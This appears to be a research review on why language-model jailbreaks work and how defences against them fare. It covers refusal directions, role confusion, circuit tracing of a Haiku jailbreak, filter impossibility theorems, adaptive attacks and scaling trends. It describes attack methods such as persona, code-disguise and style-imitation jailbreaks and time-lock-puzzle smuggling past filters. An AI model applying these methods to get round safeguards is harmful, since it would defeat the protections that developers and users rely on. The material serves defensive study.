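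### A single direction for refusal

The switch picture gained support from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

r = average on harmful instructions − average on harmless instructions

They calculated this difference at several places in each model and chose the direction r that best controlled refusal. Removing r made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues also found that one kind of automated jailbreak suppressed this direction.

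These experiments show that someone with access to a model's activations can control refusal through one direction in them. A user can change only the prompt, and different prompts may prevent refusal in different ways.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal and related responses, including refusals on safety grounds and responses to requests a model cannot carry out or questions with missing information. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

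With the safety direction removed, models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues found a core of internal features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to particular styles or subjects. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, any of which can control refusal. A single direction can therefore control refusal even though the mechanism behind it has many parts.

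### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

A model might recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal signal at the end of the formatting tokens that follow it. In Llama 2, the directions representing the two signals had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

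Strengthening either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers used another test to tell the two apart. They asked models whether an instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". When the instruction was harmless, strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction usually left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues concluded that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm and the refusal direction mainly triggers words of refusal.

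A LessWrong commenter on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. If the refusal direction only makes a model say "No", it may not control refusal in the full sense. The researchers replied that the direction does seem to work at this shallow level, and that whether models have any deeper concept of declining is an open question.

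For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector for Qwen2, which correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Qwen2's internal activity therefore often marked these requests as harmful even though the model answered them.

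The pattern varies between models and between jailbreaks. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness signal most in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. In Qwen 14B, one type of jailbreak seemed to weaken it less than others did, yet worked 96.88% of the time.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three types of jailbreak. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, and those for Qwen-2.5-7B were similar.

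| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewords the request | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

The persona jailbreak looks like competing objectives, since the harm signal was present but something outweighed refusal. The disguised request looks more like mismatched generalisation, because neither signal appeared until the model began to answer. The reworded request is hard to reconcile with a single switch for refusal, since it succeeded even though the refusal signal was present. Chua and colleagues tested only one jailbreak of each type, so others of the same type may behave differently.

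Chua and colleagues took their harmful and harmless examples from different datasets, so the directions may partly reflect differences in style or subject as well as the properties they are labeled with. They did find similar directions in five families of models.

The signals returned during the answer, but too late to change it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that models' internal signals of harm became clearer further into a harmful answer, and that they were easiest to read when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. This fits the account of shallow safety training, in which a model may detect harm throughout an answer but has learned to act on it mainly at the start.

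Chua and colleagues then trained the models to activate the two signals together, before and during an answer. Average jailbreak success fell by a factor of 4.67 for Llama and 4.75 for Qwen. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for part of the improvement.

### Tracing one jailbreak through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Measuring one or two directions shows little about how a model assembles an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) examines this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers divided the model's internal activity into features, each roughly corresponding to a concept or a simple operation. They used a method called circuit tracing to estimate which features contributed to each token of the answer. They then strengthened or suppressed some features to check whether the answer changed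 as expected.

When a user asked directly how to make something dangerous, features for the object and features for making it together activated more general features for harmful requests, which led to a refusal. The researchers suggest that the model learned about particular harms in pre-training, and that later training connected these harms to a general idea of a harmful request.

This circuit can detect when harmless parts are dangerous together. Haiku declined to write an advertisement for using two household cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when mixed, but it would write one for either product alone.

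The jailbreak in the case study conveyed the dangerous object indirectly, so the model had to work out the word. It succeeded only partly:

1. Separate groups of features worked out different parts of the word at the same time. The model never combined the parts internally, and they came together only when it wrote the word in its answer.
2. The word was now in the text, but the features for harmful requests remained weak. The two most relevant reached about 30% and 10% of their strength on the direct request. The model had not connected the object with the request for instructions.
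3. The model began its answer by restating the request, mostly through copying and ordinary grammar. The restatement activated the features for making the object at about 80% of their strength on the direct request.
4. Refusing now competed with finishing the sentence. The model had about a 5% chance of starting a refusal at this point, but it usually continued, and it refused only when a new sentence began.

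Just after the model wrote the word, the researchers strengthened a feature for making the object, to test whether the missing connection mattered. This could make the model refuse immediately. Strengthening features for the object in general raised the chance of refusal to at most 6%.

This result satisfies the stricter version of the weird-machine view. The model used its ordinary abilities to produce a word, and, as in the inflation example, this output served as an intermediate result for the next step. The safeguard did not detect the harm until the model had combined the object with the request. Making that combination apparent earlier restored the refusal.

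The same case also supports other explanations. The conflict between refusing and finishing a sentence is an example of competing objectives. Shallow safety training would explain why the refusal came late, but Haiku stopped after starting to comply, so its safety training must have affected more than the opening of a response.

The study covers one jailbreak on one model, and the researchers expect others to work differently. Circuit tracing also cannot explain why a feature stayed inactive, and it misses much of how the network moves information between tokens. When the researchers suppressed features that respond to a new sentence, the model usually refused if they held that movement fixed, but continued to comply if they let it change.

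Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traced a failed jailbreak on the same model, Haiku, and found that the refusal did not depend on the features for making the object. The model even refused a harmless version that asked how to detect the object, wrongly describing it as a request to create one. Once it began to refuse, it continued in a grammatically consistent way, just as grammar had kept the successful jailbreak going. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether the prompt resembled jailbreaks from the model's training, but they found no direct evidence of this and could not identify the root cause.

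### Role confusion

The best support for the confusable-deputy account comes from research on how models represent the source of a text. Ye and colleagues, whose gardening example showed a model relying more on style than on role markers, tested this reliance on a larger scale. They placed identical web text inside the markers for five roles and trained probes to identify the role from a model's activations. Since the text was the same each time, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

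They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in each of four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they marked users' text as the output of a software tool, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that it came from a user. The probability for "tool" never exceeded 20%.

To test whether this confusion caused attacks to succeed, the researchers attacked six models with text that imitated the style of a more trusted role. When another model reworded the text to remove the imitation but keep the argument, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%).

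The probes also predicted which attacks would succeed before the model began its answer. Across 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% in the group with the least role confusion and 90% in the group with the most. In 1,000 attempts at ordinary prompt injection against an agent, it ranged from 2% to 70%. The method assumes that roles correspond to directions in the activations, and nobody has shown that the results hold for much larger models. The results also cover only attacks that borrow another role's authority, and many jailbreaks can work without doing that.

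Role confusion may be the closest thing in this research to a weird state. Developers rarely specify every request that a model should refuse, but role markers specify where each piece of text came from, so the model's internal representation of that source can be definitely wrong. The rest of the network then processes the text normally, giving it the same authority as text that really has that role. In the gardening conversation, the same confusion did no harm, like the weird states in Dullien's flat-array server that give an attacker nothing useful.

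Whether the state is strictly weird depends on what the intended machine records. The activations might look much the same if the trusted role really had written the text. In that case, the state could be sane and only the route to it wrong. The attack would then resemble Paykin and colleagues' example of someone who becomes an administrator without permission.

### Which findings fit which account

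The idea that a single switch controls refusal explains researchers' interventions on a model better than it explains jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues could control refusal through one direction, but Chua and colleagues found three different patterns in three types of jailbreak, and in one of them the refusal signal stayed on.

Several of the other accounts can be true together because they explain different stages of a failure. In software, a missing length check explains how an attacker can corrupt memory, and the weird machine explains what the attacker can then compute. Shallow or narrow safety training may correspond to the missing check. It explains why a safeguard leaves an opening, but not how the model turns a particular prompt into a forbidden answer.

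The weird-machine view is most useful when an answer depends on a sequence of steps, as in the Haiku case, and adds little when a persona or an appeal to authority makes a model more willing to answer. Researchers could distinguish these cases by showing the model the complete request before it answers. If the model then refuses, the safeguard probably failed because the request had been split into parts. If it registers the harm and still complies, competing objectives or persuasion is the better explanation.

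| Account | Distinctive prediction | Supporting evidence | Difficulty or open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | The model registers harm but complies, and removing the conflict restores refusal | Changed instructions stopped forbidden answers from GPT-4, and the harmfulness signal survives some jailbreaks | Other jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness signal |
| Mismatched generalisation | Safeguards fail on unfamiliar inputs that the model can still process, and broader safety examples help | A request disguised as code suppressed both signals before the answer | Almost any successful prompt can count as unfamiliar |
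| Shallow safety training | Getting past the opening defeats the safeguard, and training later parts of answers helps | Such training cut success from 42–57% to 3–5% when attackers supplied the opening | Automated searches still worked, and Haiku refused after it had begun to comply |
| Reward misspecification | The training score ranks the harmful answer at least as high as a refusal | Training rarely scores recovery from a harmful opening, which is only indirect support | Requires a comparison of scores on successful jailbreaks |
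| Persuasion | Social techniques that work on people work across models without technical tricks | Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% across three models | Some of the effect may come from continuing earlier answers |
| Confusable deputy | Text gains authority by resembling a trusted source, whatever its markers say | Attack success fell from 61% to 10% without the style cues | Does not explain jailbreaks that borrow no authority |
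| Single suppressed switch | Every successful jailbreak turns off the same refusal signal | One direction could control refusal in 13 models | One type of jailbreak succeeded with the signal present |
| Weird machine | Ordinary steps pass results to one another, and revealing the combination earlier restores refusal | Strengthening the combined feature could make Haiku refuse at once | Detailed tracing covers one partly successful jailbreak, and many others may need no chain |

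## What the comparison predicts about patching

If a jailbreak is a program written in a model's ordinary abilities, a developer who blocks it removes one program but leaves the programming language in place. Dullien makes this argument about software, comparing defences that break only one way of attacking a flaw to a ban on one idiom of a programming language. A programmer who can't use one kind of loop will write another. An attacker can probably work around the ban unless the idiom is important and unavoidable.

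The workaround takes effort, but Dullien warns that this may be a one-off cost, because the attacker can reuse the new idiom against the same target. Suppose that finding it costs C and each attack then costs c. Over k attacks, the average cost is:

c + C/k

A patch matters less the more often the attacker can reuse the workaround. Dullien thinks people could have used this reasoning to predict that most early defences against return-oriented programming would fail. Defences that checked for return instructions, for example, blocked only one way of writing the attack.

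### Fixing a prompt, a family or a cause

Patches differ in how much they remove, and the prediction is strongest for the narrowest ones.

| What the patch removes | Example in software | Example in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt or exploit | A filter that recognises one malicious file | A filter that recognises one known jailbreak and close copies of it |
| A family that shares a technique | A check that detects any overflow reaching a return address | A classifier that learns to recognise a technique from examples |
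| A cause that several families depend on | A programming language that prevents writes beyond the end of a buffer | Training that teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer |

Families of jailbreaks have no agreed boundaries, so researchers may disagree about how much a patch has fixed. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 targeted one reported technique, so it fixed one family at most.

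### Do the premises hold for language models?

The prediction depends on two premises: that many different programs achieve the same effect, and that the defender sees only a sample of them.

Dullien thinks infinitely many programs can probably reach the same goal through a typical software flaw. A language model accepts inputs of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite but far too large to list. Most prompts still work after some rewording. The first premise therefore holds for individual prompts.

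The prediction is less certain for families of jailbreaks, since prompts with no words in common may rely on the same few operations. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes a defence that learns to reason about the basic operations behind known jailbreaks. The defence also worked on combinations of these operations that it had not seen in training, and on jailbreaks built from other operations. If attackers have only a limited number of operations to use, a defender may be able to defend against many jailbreaks at once.

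Different jailbreak programs can serve the same harmful request, so a defence that recognises the request under any disguise doesn't need to know every disguise. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts a selection of a model's attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. When its only harmful training examples were plainly worded requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks. Adding human-written and automatically generated jailbreaks to the training raised this only to 96.58%. Both versions let through about 98% of harmless requests. These averages don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who had studied it.

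The second premise depends on who runs the model. Software usually runs on customers' computers, so its maker may hear about an attack only if somebody reports it. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt but has to work out which ones are successful jailbreaks. If people download the model and run it themselves, the developer sees none of their prompts and cannot make them install a patch.

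Past attacks may also be a poor guide to the next one. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, on 100 plainly worded unsafe requests, and it blocked 72%. When they disguised the same requests in three ways that its training had not covered, detection fell to 50%, 20% and 12%. The idiom argument predicts this drop for a classifier that nobody updates.

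### What mathematics says about filters

Several theorems state that no filter can be perfect, which seems to go further than Dullien. Each depends on assumptions that limit what it means in practice.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that judge text by its meaning. Such a filter passes any permitted text and replaces any other with a permitted one, such as a refusal. If the text is a computer program, the filter has to work out what the program would do. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program.

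A program that runs a harmless calculation and then takes a harmful action does harm only if the calculation finishes. A filter that judged all such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but argue that the problem remains hard in practice, as the long struggle to detect malicious software shows. The theorem rules out only a filter that is right every time, so a developer can block every program that the filter cannot classify with confidence and accept that some will be harmless. The theorem also has little bearing on forbidden answers in ordinary prose.

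Their other result does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that a user can ask for the answer in any reversibly transformed form, and that the model will apply the transformation correctly. It also treats a transformed answer as forbidden if the original was forbidden and the user can recover it. For any forbidden text and any permitted text, some reversible rule turns the first into the second. A filter that sees only the output can't tell whether the user knows that rule, so it has to treat the permitted text as forbidden too. Applying this to every text leaves only two possibilities:

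P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

Here Σⁿ is the set of all outputs up to n tokens long, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

The proof allows rules that would be useless to an attacker, such as one that turns a particular recipe into a particular poem, because whoever wrote the rule would already need to have the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that a real attacker would need a more general rule, and that models may make mistakes in applying it. A filter that checks the prompt as well as the answer might also detect the request for a transformation.

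Reading the prompt does not guarantee success if the filter has much less computing power than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. A standard puzzle asks for the value of:

r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

Here p and q are large secret primes, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes has to start with r and square t times in a row, and using more processors does not help. The person who chose the primes can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

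In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and hides the result in an innocent-looking prompt. The attacker chooses t so that the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not. The theorem is that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones. In practice most filters are faster, because developers do not want checking a prompt to take as much computation as answering it.

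However, the proof constructs a model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows any instructions it finds inside them. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be "contrived". Their theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that any deployed model behaves this way. They reply that weaknesses that first seemed artificial have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million through the Ethereum blockchain in 2016.

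Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter on the model's answers can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. This result covers answers whose harm is hard to work out, such as a complicated business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. They say that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem probably matters less for requests for usable instructions, because the person asking needs an answer they can understand.

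Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. Their theorems do not rule out probes that read the model's activations, or a model that refuses on its own.

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) argues that refusal training also has a theoretical limit. The paper divides a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know about, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. The argument depends on the assumption that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but never makes them impossible.

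For a given prompt, the model assigns a probability to each of n possible answers. Su and colleagues treat this list of probabilities as a point in space. The attacker succeeds by moving the point until the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least p. If the attacker can move it by a distance of up to ε, the chance of finding a jailbreak is at least:

1 − γ_s × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

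Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The number a increases with the share of possible answers that are harmful, and γ_s measures how strongly training has concentrated models in the safest region. A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so n is large, which pushes Φ and the whole expression towards 1.

But if training has made γ_s large enough, the expression is zero or negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also provides no way to find γ_s or ε for a particular model. The threshold p can also be very small. If p is 0.001, the model counts as jailbroken even though the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get one harmful answer, and the developer might notice long before then.

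The analysis also suggested an improvement to training. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, to keep it useful. For harmful requests, this penalty pulls the model back towards a version that would answer them. Su and colleagues instead compared the model on these requests with the earlier version prompted to follow ethical standards. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. Training can therefore make jailbreaks succeed less often, even if it can never eliminate them.

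None of these theorems shows how many attempts, or how much computing time or expertise, a real attack would take. They imply at most that C in the formula for the attacker's average effort is finite, but a developer needs to know how large it is.

### Attacks designed for a particular defence

Tests of published defences support the prediction more directly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence. The defences included special system prompts, training on known attacks, and separate filters. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. Human participants in a contest also defeated every defence they faced.

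Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and did not study how little would be enough. The results therefore show that the defences could fail, but not whether the computing power needed would deter attackers. The team generally used each defence's original test, so the success rates do not show which defence was best. The defences also stayed fixed while the attackers adapted.

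Another possible explanation for these failures, besides the weird-machine view, is that learned classifiers are easy to fool whether or not the input resembles a program. An attacker can make an image classifier mistake one object for another by changing a few pixels, and according to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled*, about 9,000 papers on the subject produced no satisfactory long-term defence. These attacks involve no chain of abilities like the one in the inflation prompt.

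### Learning a family from one example

The idiom argument is weaker if a defender can learn a whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six jailbreaking strategies and three language models, each guarded by a classifier that checked the user's input. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the results.

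After one example of each strategy, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for variants kept out of training. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Without the generated examples, the average success rate across both groups of attacks was about 12%, compared with 1.3% when the classifier trained on the full set.

Peng and colleagues also tried a method that searched prompts for patterns of characters. It cut attacks of the observed kind more than 15-fold but lost more of its effect on the variants than the retrained classifier did, because it blocked particular wordings rather than learning what a family of attacks has in common.

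The variants were still modifications of known strategies, and the researchers chose them in advance. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system responds might design new strategies to exploit it, a possibility they did not test. Their approach also depends on noticing a jailbreak soon after somebody uses it, which is harder if an attacker keeps it secret and uses it rarely.

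Later systems try to automate more of this process. Yang and colleagues built a small classifier that measures how far a prompt lies from its ordinary training examples. An unusual prompt triggers an update. The classifier reached its best detection rate on new types of attack after a median of two update steps, though one type needed 38. On familiar prompts, it kept an F1 score of 85%, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

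*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in commercial use at Sangfor Technologies, which employs some of the team. The system generates harmful and harmless examples of each new threat and retrains a classifier on them. The harmless examples train the classifier not to treat an unusual style as dangerous in itself. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

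People still have to confirm each threat, and the system needs at least 30 examples to start. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so Sangfor's staff look for them in customer reports, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Some of the threats were plainly worded requests on subjects the classifier had never learned to block, such as help with gambling, rather than new techniques. To block these requests, the developer had to extend the list of forbidden subjects, and the number of ways to program the model was irrelevant.

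Rapid response limits how long a workaround lasts. If the developer blocks a family after a few uses, k stays small and the attacker has to spend the effort C again on the next family. This works best against someone who needs many answers over a long period. It offers little protection when one answer is enough to cause serious harm, and Peng and colleagues advise against relying on it alone in such cases.

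### Mitigations that ended a class of attack

The history of software only partly supports Dullien's prediction. Attackers found ways around many mitigations, including address randomisation, which moves a program's code and data to unpredictable places in memory. Dullien doubts that more randomness will help much if attackers can read important parts of memory or find attacks that work wherever the code is.

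Strong stack cookies did better. A stack cookie is a secret number stored near a function's return address. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the number. The program checks the number before the function returns and stops if it is wrong, whatever the attacker planned for the rest of the attack. Dullien describes this as certain to detect a particular class of corruption whenever the program reaches the check.

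Other remedies can eliminate memory errors themselves, though they leave other kinds of flaw in place. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* attributes about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities to memory errors and identifies two long-term ways to avoid them. Programmers can use a memory-safe language such as Python or Go, or prove mathematically that their code is correct. Rust, another memory-safe language, checks programs before they run and requires programmers to label any code that steps outside its rules as "unsafe".

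Stack cookies and memory-safe languages work because they enforce a condition that every attack in the class has to break. A buffer overflow has to write past the end of a buffer, whatever the attacker wants to do afterwards. Dullien's argument makes an exception for idioms like this one, which the attacker cannot avoid.

The closest equivalent for a jailbreak is the forbidden answer. An attacker can word the prompt in countless ways, but the answer has to contain the information in a form the user can recover. A classifier that checks answers therefore looks for something the attack needs. It is much less reliable than a stack cookie, because it has to estimate meaning. The reversible transformations that Glukhov and colleagues describe would exploit this weakness by leaving the answer readable to the user but not to the classifier.

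Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating forbidden output as a security problem and using access controls and user monitoring, as security engineers often do with flaws they cannot eliminate. These measures can limit the damage from a jailbreak even when defenders don't recognise the technique behind it.

### The case for fixing causes

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* argues that developers should stop relying on "bandaids" for particular attacks. New jailbreaks are easy to make, and even bloggers maintain lists of working ones, whereas defences take much more effort and often fail to generalise. One simple way of overriding a system prompt worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. The paper predicts that attackers will keep winning until developers invest in more principled defences that make attacks harder.

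The paper's main criticism is that developers add safety after a model has learned most of its abilities. It compares this with the system that routes traffic between internet networks, which relies heavily on trust. A network operator can falsely claim to have the best route to certain addresses and receive traffic meant for someone else. Redesigning the system would now be very expensive, so engineers add protection on top of it.

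One alternative the paper favours is a mathematical proof that an AI system's proposed actions are safe. A neural network might produce both an action and a proof, and a much simpler program would check the proof, so nobody would need to understand how the network reached its answer. But somebody first has to define "safe" precisely, and the paper acknowledges that human intentions are difficult to formalise. The lack of a precise specification makes it hard to call a jailbreak a malfunction, and it also makes it hard to prove that a model has no jailbreaks.

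High reliability can be expensive even when engineers know what a program should do. The paper cites estimates that NASA spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to reduce its errors to 0.01 per 1,000 lines. Ordinary professional software has about 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines.

Peng and colleagues' classifier learned to block most variants of a strategy from one example, which weakens the claim that defences generalise poorly. There is still a case for fixing causes, because each new family gives attackers some time before anyone responds. Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from a harmful opening. This training avoided the delay because it needed no examples of jailbreak prompts, but it stopped only some attacks. A programming language can rule out buffer overflows because they come from one well-defined error, but jailbreaks seem to have several causes, so fixing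 one leaves the families that depend on the others.

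## Whether more capable models are easier or harder to jailbreak

Developers replace their models every few months, usually with more capable ones. The weird-machine view supports both the prediction that more capable models are easier to jailbreak and the prediction that they are harder.

### Two opposed predictions

If a model's abilities are the attacker's instructions, more capable models should be easier to jailbreak, because each new ability enlarges the instruction set. With n abilities, an attacker can write nᵏ different sequences of k steps, so going from 10 abilities to 20 raises the number of five-step sequences from 100,000 to 3.2 million. Most of these would be useless, but the attacker needs only one that works. A better model also carries out each step more reliably. In a chain of ten steps that fail independently, raising each step's reliability from 95% to 99% raises the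 chance that the whole chain succeeds from about 60% to about 90%.

The prediction based on recognition is that more capable models are harder to jailbreak. A language model, unlike a processor, has to interpret a request to answer it, and a more capable model may recognise sooner what the parts of the request mean together. Claude 3.5 Haiku could already do this in simple cases, such as the advertisement for two cleaning products that are dangerous only when mixed.

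Researchers could test the instruction-set prediction by increasing a model's capability while keeping its safety training and the attacker the same. If the prediction is correct, jailbreaks should succeed more often, especially those with many steps. The recognition prediction implies that they should succeed less often, especially when the model has more time to reason. Capability may also matter little compared with the work developers put into safeguards.

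In jailbreak tests, a weak model may resist a complicated jailbreak only because it cannot follow the instructions, and this can look like robustness.

### Model, system and harm

"Harder to jailbreak" can refer to the model or to the whole product, and people often confuse both with the question of how dangerous a jailbreak would be. A simple formula separates them:

expected harm per attempt = P(model complies) × P(other safeguards miss it) × harm from one success

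The probability that the model complies with a jailbreak attempt measures the model's own robustness. Multiplying it by the probability that the classifiers and other safeguards miss the attempt gives a measure of the whole system's robustness. The harm from a successful jailbreak depends mostly on what the model can do.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much refusal rates can depend on the safeguards added to a model. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, tested several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One test used requests for help evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. An early variant with the biological classifiers switched off refused 2.1% of the requests, while variants with the full production safeguards refused all of them.

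After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100% of requests even with the classifiers off, up from 2.1%, although the underlying model was no more capable. The test did not measure whether these refusals would withstand a jailbreak.

Public rankings can mix the two kinds of robustness. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that tests closed models through their developers' services and tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because a person who wanted to misuse a downloaded model would not add a classifier. But a closed model's higher score may be due to the safeguards around it.

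### Model size and adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of model size alone in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned most of these into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or deciding whether a film review was positive. An automated attack then added text to each input. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the original input correctly, so that they would not mistake lack of ability for lack of robustness.

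Larger models were often more robust, but not reliably. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

The results were more consistent for Qwen2.5 chat models, which had safety training. Larger models resisted attacks involving harmful requests better than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example.

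Their experiments with adversarial training support this explanation. In adversarial training, developers attack a model, add the attacked inputs to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more computation overall, because each round required more.

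The attacker can also spend more. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power A an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after the defender had spent D on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly:

A = c × Dˢ, with s < 1

If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much computing power each time the defender doubled theirs. The exponent s was below 1 at every model size, so attackers had the advantage. But the advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that very large models might eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend.

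Larger models were also more resistant to an attack that differed slightly from the one in training. After training on attack text added at the end of the input, they were better than small models at resisting attack text placed a little earlier. No model reliably resisted attack text placed at the beginning.

These attacks search for text that confuses a classifier, and the text doesn't have to give the model any instructions. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether new abilities help attackers. They are more relevant to the classifiers that guard language models.

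In Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack. In a separate comparison of training stages, safety declined after two later stages, one that trained the model on preferred answers and one that rewarded answers a program could check. Training that improves a model's abilities can therefore weaken its refusals.

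### The gap between attacker and target

Attackers can also use language models to write jailbreaks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the safety training from 22 open models so that these would not refuse to act as attackers. The attackers used four methods that imitate human attempts and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

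The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were better attackers, and most were also harder targets. Success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues described this with the formula:

logit(success rate) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The typical values across the targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which give these predictions:

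| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 62% | 73% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 82% | 7% |

Panfilov and colleagues used the formula to forecast how often human attackers would succeed against future models, assuming that a skilled human would score 89.8% on the test. The formula gives such a person a success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 95%, and less than 1% against one that scores 99%.

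The targets differed in more than capability, which weakens this apparent support for the recognition prediction. More capable models are often newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety. Four early Llama models from Meta were much more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that three refused too readily in general and that the fourth had received adversarial training. Most later Llama models were more capable but lacked this unusual robustness.

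The forecast also assumes that people will attack much as the models in the experiment did. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people learn over time and can reuse a trick on a new request after it has worked on another. People can also get help from a capable open-weight model, which would narrow the gap. A product that stays on the market unchanged may therefore become easier to jailbreak as better open models appear.

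### More time to reason

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before answering, and developers can control how much reasoning they do. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, varying how much the models reasoned without changing their training.

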